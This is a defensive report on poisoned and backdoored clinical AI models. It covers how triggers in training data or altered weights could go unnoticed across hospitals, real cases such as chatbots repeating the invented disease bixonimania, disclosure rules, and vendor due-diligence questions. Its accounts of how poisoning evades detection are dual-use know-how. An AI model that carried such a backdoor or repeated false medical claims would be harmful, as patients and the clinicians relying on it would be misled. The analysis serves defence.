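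The projection of 50 to 200 institutions could be too low for a popular model, since one language model inside a widely used EHR could reach far more. The 2025 hospital survey cannot confirm this, because it did not record which models the tools used. Abtahi and colleagues point out that hospitals that develop their own AI face the same problem, because they usually start from someone else's pre-trained model.

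However, an attacker who has to place the trigger needs help at every hospital. A naturally occurring trigger removes that need, but staff may notice the failures it causes.

An invented example gives a sense of how visible such failures would be. Suppose that 100 hospitals use the X-ray triage tool and that each takes 1,000 films a year that show pneumonia. The tool normally gives 100 of those films a low score, and a backdoor adds seven more at each hospital. Chance alone makes one hospital's yearly count vary by about

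*√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5*

so seven extra misses would look like ordinary bad luck. Across all the hospitals there would be 700 extra misses, and chance variation in the total would be only about

*√(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 95*

Anyone who pooled the records and had a reliable baseline could see that something was wrong, though not what had caused it. The example supports Abtahi and colleagues' claim that no single hospital would see the pattern. It also suggests that the long delay they project depends on nobody pooling the records.

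The evidence about clinicians is the weakest of the six. Abtahi and colleagues argue that poisoned outputs would look like normal ones, which is plausible, but they present no test of whether clinicians would act on them. Whether clinicians would do so probably depends on the product. A radiologist eventually reads every film in the triage queue, so a backdoor there delays the reading, which can be dangerous, but doesn't decide the diagnosis. A wrong dose in a long draft note seems more likely to go unnoticed, because the busy doctor who signs the note may be the only person who checks it.

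### SolarWinds

Abtahi and colleagues cite as a precedent the attack on SolarWinds, a US company that makes network-management software called Orion. The US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) dates the start of the campaign to September 2019 and attributes it to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers inserted malicious code into Orion updates, which, according to SecurityWeek, went out between March and June 2020. Customers had little reason to suspect updates from the vendor itself. Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers* reported that the spying went unnoticed for almost nine months.

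SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of its customers. Accounts of the attack often give the number of victims as 18,000, but the company says that figure counts customers who might have been vulnerable, based on downloads of the affected versions, and includes some whom the code could not have affected. SecurityWeek gives the US government's count as roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or about 0.6% of 18,000. According to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*, the attackers picked customers of high intelligence value.

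SolarWinds is good evidence that an attacker can use a trusted supplier's release process to reach thousands of organisations and stay hidden for months. But of the 18,000 organisations that received the compromised update, the spies chose only about 100 as targets. A trigger could similarly limit which hospitals a poisoned model harms, so counting every hospital that uses the model could overstate the harm.

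The nine months fall within the range that Abtahi and colleagues project for detection. But this is one case, and it involved a hidden program, which is easier to find than poisoned weights. The attack provides no evidence about how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a model or whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

### Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handles insurance checks, prescriptions and payments for much of the US health system. On February 21, 2024, a criminal group called ALPHV BlackCat encrypted large parts of its systems to extort a ransom. The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents hospitals, reports in *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* that the company processed 15 billion transactions a year and touched one in three patient records, and that every hospital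 in the country felt the effects of the attack directly or indirectly.

The association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals in March 2024. Of these, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, including delays in authorising necessary treatment, and 94% reported financial harm. A third said the attack had disrupted more than half of their revenue. More than 80% reported cash flow problems, and nearly 60% of that group put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more (AHA, 2024). Hospitals reported these effects themselves, and badly affected ones may have been more likely to answer, but the survey leaves little doubt that the damage was widespread.

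The attack on Change Healthcare is the best evidence for the premise about shared dependence. Hospitals that had never been attacked themselves could not do routine work because one company had stopped functioning. The attack does not support the premises about hidden harm, because everyone knew at once that something had failed. Recovery was still slow. 60% of hospitals said they needed two weeks to three months to return to normal after Change Healthcare was fully working again. A hospital that had to withdraw a poisoned model might face a similar delay if its staff had come to depend on the tool.

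### Practice Fusion

Practice Fusion made EHR software. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020), it supported itself through drug advertising instead of software sales. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that the company admitted asking an opioid manufacturer for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

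MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme* reports, citing court documents, that Practice Fusion's system generated more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019. The criminal charge alleged that the pain alerts were inconsistent with federal guidelines, according to Dorsey & Whitney.

Practice Fusion settled other parts of the case without any finding of liability, so they remain allegations. They include 13 similar arrangements with drug companies. Prosecutors also alleged that the company obtained official certification by concealing that its software could not export patient summaries as required. A buyer who relied on the certificate would not have learned of this alleged defect.

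The vendor wrote the alerts on purpose, much like the X-ray company in the earlier hard case that secretly steers patients towards its own CT service. No hacker or poisoned model was involved. The case does provide a motive, which the six premises leave out. A drug company was willing to pay almost $1 million to influence prescriptions, whereas the false articles in the experiment on The Pile cost less than $100.

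The case provides less evidence that clinicians fail to catch bad advice. The Department of Justice states that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after receiving the alerts, but this does not show how many they would have written anyway. It is also unclear whether an attacker with money would poison a model when they could pay a vendor for the influence.

### The record of real incidents

In January 2026, Abtahi and colleagues treated the poisoning of clinical AI as a danger that had not yet caused a documented disaster. A case may have come to light since, but the available evidence does not show that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was one.

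The nearest real case involved public chatbots. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts how Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 they posted two blog posts and two research reports about it on public websites. The reports thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the whole paper was made up.

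By April, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these responses answered questions about discoloured eyelids that never named the condition. Some scientists also cited the fake reports in their work.

Four documents were enough to make several widely used chatbots give false medical answers. But none was a clinical product that a hospital had bought, and the account does not establish how the false information reached the chatbots. The short time between the documents' publication and the false answers suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the documents through web search, which would not count as data poisoning.

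How much comfort a hospital can take from a lack of confirmed cases depends on how often someone would detect and report an attack. If there have been *n* attacks, and each has an independent chance *d* of coming to light, then

*chance of no reports = (1 − d)ⁿ*

If ten attacks each have a 5% chance of being detected, there is a 60% chance that nobody reports any of them. If each has a 50% chance, the figure is about one in a thousand. Suppose someone is initially 20% confident that ten attacks have happened and otherwise believes there were none. If no reports appear, their confidence should fall to about 13% in the first case and almost zero in the second. Detection of poisoned clinical models is probably closer to the first case, since few hospitals look for them and a failure can resemble bias or drift. A lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence against attacks, although weak detection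 isn't a reason to think they have happened.

### Whether ordinary failures should come first

Hospitals have limited money for safety, and there is a strong case for spending it on ordinary errors, outages and data breaches before poisoning, because these failures are already happening. One attack on one company affected patient care at about three-quarters of the hospitals in the AHA's survey. AI products also make dangerous mistakes without any attacker. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* cites a 2026 report by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, which found that chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented parts of the body.

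Hospitals also have a better idea of how to handle ordinary failures than poisoning. The AHA reports that the effects of the Change Healthcare attack varied with a hospital's cash reserves and whether it had more than one vendor. Abtahi and colleagues' main proposed defence against poisoning is to run several different models on the same cases and have staff investigate unusual patterns of disagreement. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the idea for this purpose and that its cost and the number of false alarms are unknown. It would make more sense for a hospital to arrange a backup for its most important vendor before paying for this defence.

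The main reply is that failures in a shared model tend to affect many hospitals at once. Wan and colleagues describe a widely used language model as a "single point of failure", and their experiments suggest that the problem can extend beyond one product. They poisoned five training datasets, and the models then made errors on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. Two hospital products that do different jobs could therefore fail on the same phrase if their vendors built them on the same poisoned model.

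Correlation does not by itself increase the average amount of harm. Suppose that each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is one, whether the hospitals use separate models or share one. What changes is the spread around that average. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two hospitals, the variance of the number of failures is

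*100 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 99ρ)*

If the hospitals use separate models and *ρ* = 0, the variance is about 1, and the chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 share a model and always fail together, *ρ* = 1, the variance is 99, and there is a 1% chance that every hospital fails in the same year.

This justifies extra spending if 100 failures at once are worse than 100 spread over a century, and for hospitals they probably are. A hospital whose triage tool fails can normally send films to a neighbouring hospital or compare results with it. If the neighbour has the same faulty tool, it may have no staff to spare, and the comparison may show nothing unusual. Abtahi and colleagues' proposed defence has the same weakness, because products from different vendors can give the same wrong answer if they are built on the same base model.

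The reply is a good argument for taking shared models seriously, but it isn't specific to poisoning. An honest mistake in a shared model also reaches every hospital that uses it, and the Change Healthcare attack also affected many hospitals at once. An attacker who poisons a model can choose which patients to harm or when, which makes the worst cases worse but doesn't make them more likely than an ordinary fault.

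An individual hospital should therefore probably deal with ordinary failures first, and prefer measures that would also limit the damage from a poisoned model, such as rehearsing how to work without the tool. Priorities are different for organisations that deal with many hospitals. Each hospital suffers only its own part of a shared failure and rarely sees the rest, so hospitals acting separately are likely to spend too little on preventing one. Abtahi and colleagues want regulators to require that medical AI products be tested for resistance to poisoning before they go on sale, which would make each vendor test once instead of leaving it to every buyer.

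## What buyers can learn about a vendor's training data

Before buying a product, a hospital can ask the vendor where the training data came from. The vendor may provide a description of the data, a list of its sources, records of how people handled it, or the data itself. Each reveals different kinds of poisoning, but most US and EU disclosure rules give hospitals little more than a description.

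### Four levels of visibility

| What the hospital sees | Example for the X-ray tool | Poisoning it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the data | 24,000 adult chest films from four partner hospitals and a public dataset, taken between 2014 and 2022 | None directly, though it may show that outsiders could have contributed |
| A list of sources | The name, version and download date of the public dataset and the base model, and the name of the labelling contractor | Poisoning that someone has already found in one of those sources |
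| Records of handling | A log of who labelled or relabelled each film and when, with fingerprints of the files at each stage | Changes made while someone was keeping records, such as a burst of false labels or a swapped weights file |
| The data | The films and their labels | Wrong labels, and unusual marks that always go with the same label |

A description of the training data mainly helps a hospital judge whether the films resemble those of its own patients. This helps guard against bias but does very little against poisoning, because the description in the table would still be accurate if someone relabelled 120 of the 24,000 films.

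A list of data sources helps against tampering only once someone has discovered it. If researchers report that an attacker tampered with version 3 of a public dataset, a hospital with the list can find out the same day whether its tool was trained on that version. Download dates matter for datasets distributed as web addresses, because the images at those addresses can change.

Records of how the training data was handled are the best evidence of whether a fault was deliberate. In the case of the missed pneumonia, if the log shows that one account changed 120 labels from "pneumonia" to "normal" in one night, all on films with the unusual side marker, an investigator has a strong case for an attack. If the labels were already wrong when they arrived from a partner hospital, bias is more likely. But the records cover only what happened after someone began keeping them, and an intruder who can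 change the labels may be able to change the log too.

Access to the data seems as if it should settle everything, but its value depends on how much of the data anyone can examine. If a share *p* of the examples is poisoned and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, then

*chance of seeing at least one poisoned example = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 120 of 24,000 films are poisoned (0.5%), a radiologist who rereads 500 random films has a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned film, but will see only two or three on average and may take them for honest mistakes. Large language models are much harder to check. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned was trained on 260 billion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the 250 poisoned documents were among about 260 million. Someone who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones.

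Software can search the whole dataset, and a table comparing side markers with labels would expose the relabelled films at once. But someone has to think of making that comparison, and a trigger can be almost any feature. Searching the data would not reveal tampering with the model's weights, because that attack leaves the data unchanged. Only a fingerprint of the weights taken when training ended would show that they had changed since.

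### Why a vendor may have no answer

The maker of the X-ray tool knows where its chest films came from but may know almost nothing about the web photographs behind the base model. Plexal and GCSCC point out that outsourced labelling can also obscure the source and quality of the data, making errors difficult to trace. If the university group deleted the photographs after training, even the group can't establish what was in them.

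In other cases the supplier knows what the data contains but keeps it secret, perhaps to protect itself from competitors or copyright claims. Secrecy can also help security, because a public list of sources shows attackers where to plant material. The attack on lapsed web addresses relied on such a list. This risk is a fair reason not to publish every source on the web, but a weaker reason to withhold the list from a vendor or hospital that has agreed to keep it confidential.

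Patient privacy may prevent the vendor from showing the films themselves, and its agreements with partner hospitals may further limit what it can share. But privacy is a poor reason for withholding the name of a public dataset or the date when someone changed a label. The vendor can replace patient numbers in a log with codes and share the rest.

When a vendor doesn't answer a question about its training data, it helps to find out whether it is withholding the answer or doesn't know it. If the vendor doesn't know, no contract clause will produce the information, and the hospital has to decide whether to accept the model without it. If the vendor is withholding the answer, the hospital can negotiate or go elsewhere. Plexal and GCSCC report that 28% of the organisations in their workshop had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. No whole number of the 13 organisations comes to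 28%, so the figure probably means five of the 18 people who answered the survey.

### How much the largest developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores major AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the first edition, in October 2023, covered ten developers, whose average score was 37 out of 100. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the topics developers disclosed least about, so the overall average probably overstates how open they are on the topic that matters most here.

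The 18-point fall doesn't measure how much information developers withdrew, because the index also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions, made several harder to satisfy, and added companies they had not scored before, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. The index is therefore better evidence that disclosure was low in 2025 than that it declined.

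Companies also differ widely in transparency. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a leading group scoring around 75, a middle group around 35 and a bottom group around 15. If some developers can reach 75, the others' secrecy is at least partly a choice. A vendor building a note-writing assistant can consider these differences when it picks a hosted model.

A high score doesn't show that a developer's data is clean, though. The index measures disclosure on many subjects, such as the wages paid to data labelers, and a developer could be open about a dataset that someone had poisoned.

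### The US certification rule

In the US, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies EHR software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. ONC removed this requirement in a rule called HTI-5, which it published on October 28, 2026. The rule takes effect on December 28.

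Hospitals are losing the disclosures required by the regulation text in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024). Developers had to give the criteria for including or excluding patients from the training data, and describe how well the data represented different groups and how relevant it was to the place where hospitals would use the tool. They could mark some other facts as unavailable, including the results of outside validation, but not these. They did not have to name the datasets, the base model or the people who labelled the examples. Of the four levels, the required disclosures count as a description.

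Some of the other attributes were more useful against a dishonest vendor. Developers had to disclose who paid for the technical work on a tool, including alerts based on published evidence. An honest answer would have exposed an arrangement like Practice Fusion's, in which an opioid manufacturer paid for a prescribing alert. But a company that takes such payments has a reason not to disclose them.

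The rule also required developers to analyse each predictive tool's risks, including its robustness and security, and to have policies on how they acquired and managed data. These requirements came closest to addressing poisoning, but the hospital's right of access covered only the source attributes, not the vendor's internal records.

The disclosure duty also had a large gap. According to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), developers had to supply the information only for tools they provided as part of their certified software. A hospital that bought the X-ray tool directly from its maker would have received nothing under this rule. The hospital could still enter its own information, because the EHR software had to let selected staff fill in the attributes and add new ones, such as the name of the base model.

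In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and stripping the source attributes from the decision-support criterion. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments and that the AHA asked it to keep the decision-support requirements. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. Like a nutrition label, they list what a product contains but don't show whether someone has tampered with it.

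ONC removed the source attributes, the right to view and edit them, and the risk management requirement in full, though it abandoned many of the other cuts it had proposed. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the final rule removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34.

Its reasons, as summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Some commenters replied that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee AI products. This seems the better argument, because a purchasing committee can use the criteria that shaped a training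 set even if a doctor on a night shift can't. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools inside the electronic health record fall outside FDA review.

For poisoning, the loss is smaller than it may appear, because the attributes would rarely have revealed an attack. Hospitals still lose a standard set of answers to build on, and vendors lose a legal reason to prepare them. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that contracts will replace many of the removed requirements. It also notes that ONC's analysis assumes developers will invest their savings instead of lowering prices, so hospitals should not count on a discount to pay for the extra checking.

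Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC could revisit oversight of AI in its next rule, HTI-6, which it might propose before the end of 2026, but that it is unclear whether ONC will seek new transparency requirements.

### What the FDA asks for

The X-ray tool is a medical device under US law, so its maker has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. A note-writing assistant that only drafts documentation usually isn't a device, so what follows would not apply to it.

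Since 2023, US law has required the makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and other ready-made software in the product. FDA guidance recommends that makers also give it to users. For the X-ray tool, the list would include the version of PyTorch, so a hospital could check whether that version was affected by an incident such as the malicious PyTorch package of 2022. But the law covers software components, so a maker can comply without identifying the photographs used to train the base model or the contractor who labelled the chest films.

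The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that makers explain how they collected and labelled their training data, and it names data poisoning as a threat to consider. Such guidance is not legally binding. Makers give their detailed answers to the FDA, but the public normally sees only a short summary of an authorised device, so a hospital that wants the rest has to ask the maker.

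### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as the language model behind the note-writing assistant, and for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices.

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | Anyone | The main sources used to train a general-purpose model | Since August 2, 2025; from August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
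| Documentation for companies that build on a general-purpose model | The vendor | The type and origin of the data and how the developer curated it | The same dates, but most open models are exempt |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Regulators and the bodies that assess devices | Where the data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it | August 2, 2028 for medical devices |
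| Instructions for use of a high-risk system | The hospital | Relevant information about the training data, where appropriate | August 2, 2028 for medical devices |

The 2028 date replaces an August 2027 deadline for medical devices. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems in a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products now have until December 2, 2027.

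The public summary is the only one of these that a hospital can read without asking anyone. The European Commission's template requires developers to name their large public datasets and, for web pages they collected themselves, the top 10% of websites by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer. The summary might show that a model was trained on text from a site known for false health advice, but developers wouldn't have to list a little-known blog that contained a poisoned comment.

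The summary is also less useful for the X-ray tool than for the note-writing assistant. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a general-purpose model is normally one that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that only recognises objects in photographs would probably fall outside the definition, so the university group would not have to publish a summary.

The documentation for high-risk systems covers much more of what an investigator would want, including how the training data was labelled. The Act also requires makers of these systems to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and pre-trained components. But only regulators and assessment bodies see the full documentation. A European hospital will have to rely on their review, which for medical devices will not cover these duties until 2028.

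### Model cards and AI bills of materials

A model card is a short document about one model's purpose, performance, limits and training data. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 and allowed for minimal information about training data where developers could not disclose more. The ONC attributes are a form of model card. Cards are written to help people judge whether a model suits a task, and most give at best a description of the training data.

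An AI bill of materials is a structured list of the models, datasets, software and services inside a product. It extends the software bill of materials to cover models and datasets. Two common formats for software bills, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for these, so a computer can search many bills at once. Plexal and GCSCC recommend AI bills of materials as a safeguard against poisoned data and poisoned models.

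A complete bill of materials for the X-ray tool would have separate entries for the base model, each set of chest films, the software libraries and the rented computers. The invented entry below is for the base model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Image model, version 2.1 |
| Supplier | University group, through a public repository |
| Obtained | March 3, 2025 |
| Fingerprint | Recorded at download; matched the value on the group's own website |
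| Training data | Web photographs, from a list of addresses published in 2021 |
| Data collected | Pictures downloaded in 2023; no comparison with the originals |
| Data kept | No |
| Changes by the vendor | All weights fine-tuned on chest films in June 2025 |
| Used in | Triage tool, versions 4.0 to 4.3 |
| Not known | Who contributed the photographs; whether the group tested for backdoors |

The dates are the most informative part of the entry. The group downloaded the pictures two years after the list appeared and did not compare them with the originals. During those two years, anyone could have bought a lapsed website and replaced its pictures. The entry doesn't show that anyone did, and nobody can check because the group kept no copies. A careful buyer would conclude that the base model was open to poisoning and want other evidence, such as tests, before relying on the tool.

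The base model's entry in a bill of materials is also useful after purchase. If someone finds a backdoor in version 2.1 of an image model, the hospital can look up which of its products contain that version. Bills of materials from many vendors would also provide the first decent count of how many products share a base model. That count would help test the argument that one compromised supplier could harm many hospitals.

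A bill of materials is only as reliable as the vendor's knowledge and honesty. For the note-writing assistant, the entry for the hosted model might contain little more than the provider's name, a version name and a link to a public summary. The fingerprint field would be empty because the vendor never receives the model file. A blank field is still better than no field, since it shows the hospital what the vendor doesn't know. A vendor can also fill in every field correctly and still ship a model with undetected poisoning.

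### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signing lets a buyer check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since that person signed it. The signer first computes the file's fingerprint, a short number that depends on every bit in the file. If anyone alters even one weight, the fingerprint will almost certainly be completely different. The signer then combines the fingerprint with a secret key:

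*signature = Sign(secret key, fingerprint of the file)*

The buyer computes the fingerprint of the file it received and checks it against the signature with a matching public key:

*Check(public key, fingerprint of the received file, signature) = valid or invalid*

Nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a different file. A signature is therefore stronger than a fingerprint on a web page, because an intruder could replace the fingerprint along with the model. The buyer still needs the vendor's real public key. An impostor with a near-identical name, as in the PoisonGPT demonstration, could sign an altered model with its own key, and the signature would verify for a buyer who trusted that key.

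Suppose the vendor finishes training the X-ray tool on June 20, signs the weights on July 1, and delivers them to the hospital on July 8. Whether the hospital's check detects tampering depends on when the tampering happened.

| What the attacker did | Result of the hospital's check |
|---|---|
| Relabelled training films in March | Valid |
| Altered the finished weights on June 25 | Valid |
| Swapped the file on the download server on July 5 | Invalid |
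| Stole the vendor's secret key and signed an altered file on July 5 | Valid |

In the first two cases, the vendor unknowingly signed a model that was already poisoned, so the signature is valid. If the signing key is secure, a valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed, but it is not evidence that the training was clean.

Fine-tuning can also prevent the hospital from checking earlier signatures. If the university group signed its base model, the vendor can check that signature when it downloads the file. But fine-tuning all the weights produces a different file, which the hospital can't check against the group's signature. The hospital has to trust the vendor's record of that check, which is one reason to include that record in the bill of materials. If the vendor ships an adapter separately instead, the base model's file stays the same and the hospital can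 verify both files.

People can sign datasets, not just models. If the maintainers of the public chest X-ray dataset had signed it on release, the vendor could have detected labels changed later in a copy, but not false labels that a contributor submitted before the release.

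## Due diligence questions and contract terms

A hospital has to decide whether to buy an AI product without knowing everything about how its makers trained it. Due diligence means gathering enough evidence to make that decision, and the amount needed depends on how much harm the product could do. A tool that sorts X-rays needs more evidence than one that schedules meetings.

Certification and testing can supply part of the evidence. Suppose the maker of the X-ray tool has a good SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The report could be accurate even if the public dataset contained false labels, because the vendor downloaded that dataset through an approved channel. The tool could also pass the hospital's own test if none of the hospital's films had the trigger. Due diligence therefore includes asking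 whether anyone checked the labels.

### The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide

Much of the detailed US advice on buying healthcare AI is in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The Council is a coalition of private healthcare organisations that advises the government, and its guide is free and voluntary. The guide divides a product's life into seven phases: deciding whether the hospital needs AI (Phase 0), examining the vendor (1), negotiating the contract (2), installing the product (3), monitoring it (4), responding to incidents (5) and retiring it (6).

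The guide's two co-leads are Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells vendor-risk software to hospitals, and Samantha Jacques of the hospital group McLaren Health. Contributors include people from device makers such as Philips and Boston Scientific. Censinet benefits if hospitals assess more vendors in more detail, which is a reason to be sceptical about how much assessment the guide recommends, but readers can judge the individual questions on their merits.

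In Phase 0, the hospital assigns the product one of four impact levels, which determine how closely it examines the vendor.

| Level | What a failure could do | Examples from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Little or nothing, and users easily spot errors | Email autocomplete, meeting scheduling |
| Medium | Affect individual patients, though people review all outputs | Decision support where the clinician makes the final decision |
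| High | Affect multiple patients through important decisions | AI-driven triage, automated dosing recommendations |
| Critical | Cause serious harm or death with little or no human control | AI-controlled ventilators and insulin pumps |

The X-ray tool belongs at the High level because the Council gives triage as an example of that level. A hospital that worries about poisoning also has good reason to treat the note-writing assistant as High if other staff rely on its notes to prescribe. The assistant seems to fit Medium because a doctor reviews each draft, but that level depends on the review catching mistakes, and a doctor may not notice that a draft leaves out a penicillin allergy.

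The guide lists seven questions for the hospital to answer before it approaches a vendor, 25 standard questions for the vendor and 69 about AI. Several concern data lineage, or the provenance of the training data. They cover the data's sources, the vendor's quality checks and whether the vendor can trace data from source to output.

Only one of the 101 questions mentions data poisoning. It asks what controls prevent "data poisoning or adversarial inputs", and its follow-ups cover input validation, adversarial attacks and monitoring for unusual inputs or behaviour. None of them mentions training data. A vendor could answer by describing how it filters requests while the product runs, but those filters would do nothing about false labels in its training set.

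### Six questions about poisoning

The six questions below adapt the Council's list to poisoning.

| Question for the vendor | Weak answer | Strong answer | Supporting document | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which models, datasets and labelling contractors went into this version? | "We use leading AI models" | Names, versions and download dates, with the gaps marked | AI bill of materials | Whether any component was already poisoned |
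| 2. Who could add or change training examples, including through customers' corrections? | "Only authorised people" | Named roles, a second reader for changed labels, and a limit on each source's share | Access list and extract from the change log | False labels added before the log began |
| 3. How did you look for poisoning, and what did you find? | "We curate our data carefully" | The methods, how much data they covered, the problems found and the attacks they would miss | Dated report for this version | Triggers that nobody thought to look for |
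| 4. How do you know that the weights in use are the ones you tested? | "We encrypt everything" | A fingerprint taken when training ended and checked at every later step | Fingerprint records and signature | Tampering before the first fingerprint |
| 5. What can change without our consent, and how far back can you go? | "You always get the latest model" | A list of the parts, who controls each one, and a rehearsed return to an old version | Release history and record of the rehearsal | Changes that an upstream supplier doesn't announce |
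| 6. If someone reports a poisoned component tomorrow, how will you find out and trace the affected customers? | "We comply with all notification laws" | A named person who watches for reports, and a tested way to match components to customers | Incident plan and results of an exercise | Poisoning that nobody has discovered |

The second half of question 3 is useful because large datasets nearly always contain some wrong labels. A vendor that reports finding 300 and explains what it did about them has probably checked for errors, while one that found none may not have looked very hard.

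The maker of the X-ray tool should do well on questions 4 and 5. It has the weights, so it can fingerprint them, and the model changes only when the vendor releases a new version. On question 2, it can produce the change log for its chest films but not for the web photographs used to train the base model, which the university group has deleted. Question 6 may reveal another problem, because the group doesn't know the vendor exists and so can't send it a warning. The vendor has to watch the repository itself.

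The hospital could then ask the vendor to rebuild the tool on a base model with better records. It could also accept the incomplete records and limit the harm, for instance by requiring a radiologist to open every film within two hours, whatever its score. The woman with pneumonia would have waited at most two hours instead of nine, and the rule would work equally well against bias, drift or unintentional errors.

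The note-writing assistant's vendor can name the hosted model but probably can't say much about its training data. It can't answer question 4 as written, because it never receives the weights. The best available substitute is evidence that the vendor regularly compares the model's current answers with saved ones. In response to question 5, the vendor should explain that it controls its instructions and document library, while the provider controls the model and decides when to retire it.

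Question 2 may be the most useful to ask about the assistant, because it concerns something the vendor can change. If the vendor trains one shared model on corrections from every customer, the hospital can ask for a second check on those corrections or for a separate adapter. The remaining uncertainty about the base model is much the same for any product built on it, so choosing another vendor helps only if that vendor uses a different model.

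### How much an answer is worth

A vendor with poor controls can write a good answer too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30% of vendors control their training data well. Of these, 95% give a strong answer, but so do 60% of the others. After a strong answer,

*chance that the controls are good = (0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 40%*

The answer has raised the hospital's confidence from 30% to only 40%. If the hospital also asks for the supporting document, and only 10% of the poor vendors can produce a convincing one, the figure becomes

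*(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 80%*

A hospital learns more by asking for evidence that a careless vendor would find hard to fake. An extract from a label log is harder to fake than a policy document.

There is some evidence that questionnaires predict ordinary security. In 2023, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their cyber insurance claims. Companies that reported certain controls, such as hardening their systems against attack, had fewer incidents. However, companies applying for insurance have a stronger reason to answer accurately than vendors trying to close a sale, because an insurer may refuse to pay after a false answer. The comparison also provides little evidence about poisoning, which such questionnaires weren't designed to measure.

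A hospital can attach the vendor's answers to the contract and have the vendor warrant that they are true. This gives the vendor a similar reason to answer accurately, because a false answer would be a breach of contract.

### Clauses that matter for poisoning

The Council provides 17 sample clauses for commercial contracts. They are a useful start, but most cover privacy, outages and visible failures, and several need changes to help against a poisoned model.

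The sample clause on updates requires the vendor to send release notes, including any modifications to the AI model, at least 30 days before an update. The Council suggests 72 hours for security patches. A vendor might retrain the X-ray tool on 5,000 new films without adding any feature, and those films could introduce a backdoor. The Council's general list of terms covers new training data but the sample clause does not, so the hospital should make sure the notice includes it.

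The same clause lets the hospital delay or reject updates "that do not meet validation criteria". A backdoored update would probably meet those criteria, so the hospital could also ask for the right to refuse an update if the vendor can't document where the new data or base model came from. Refusing an update may leave a known security hole in place. Where the software allows it, the contract should let the hospital keep the old model while it installs security patches for the code around it.

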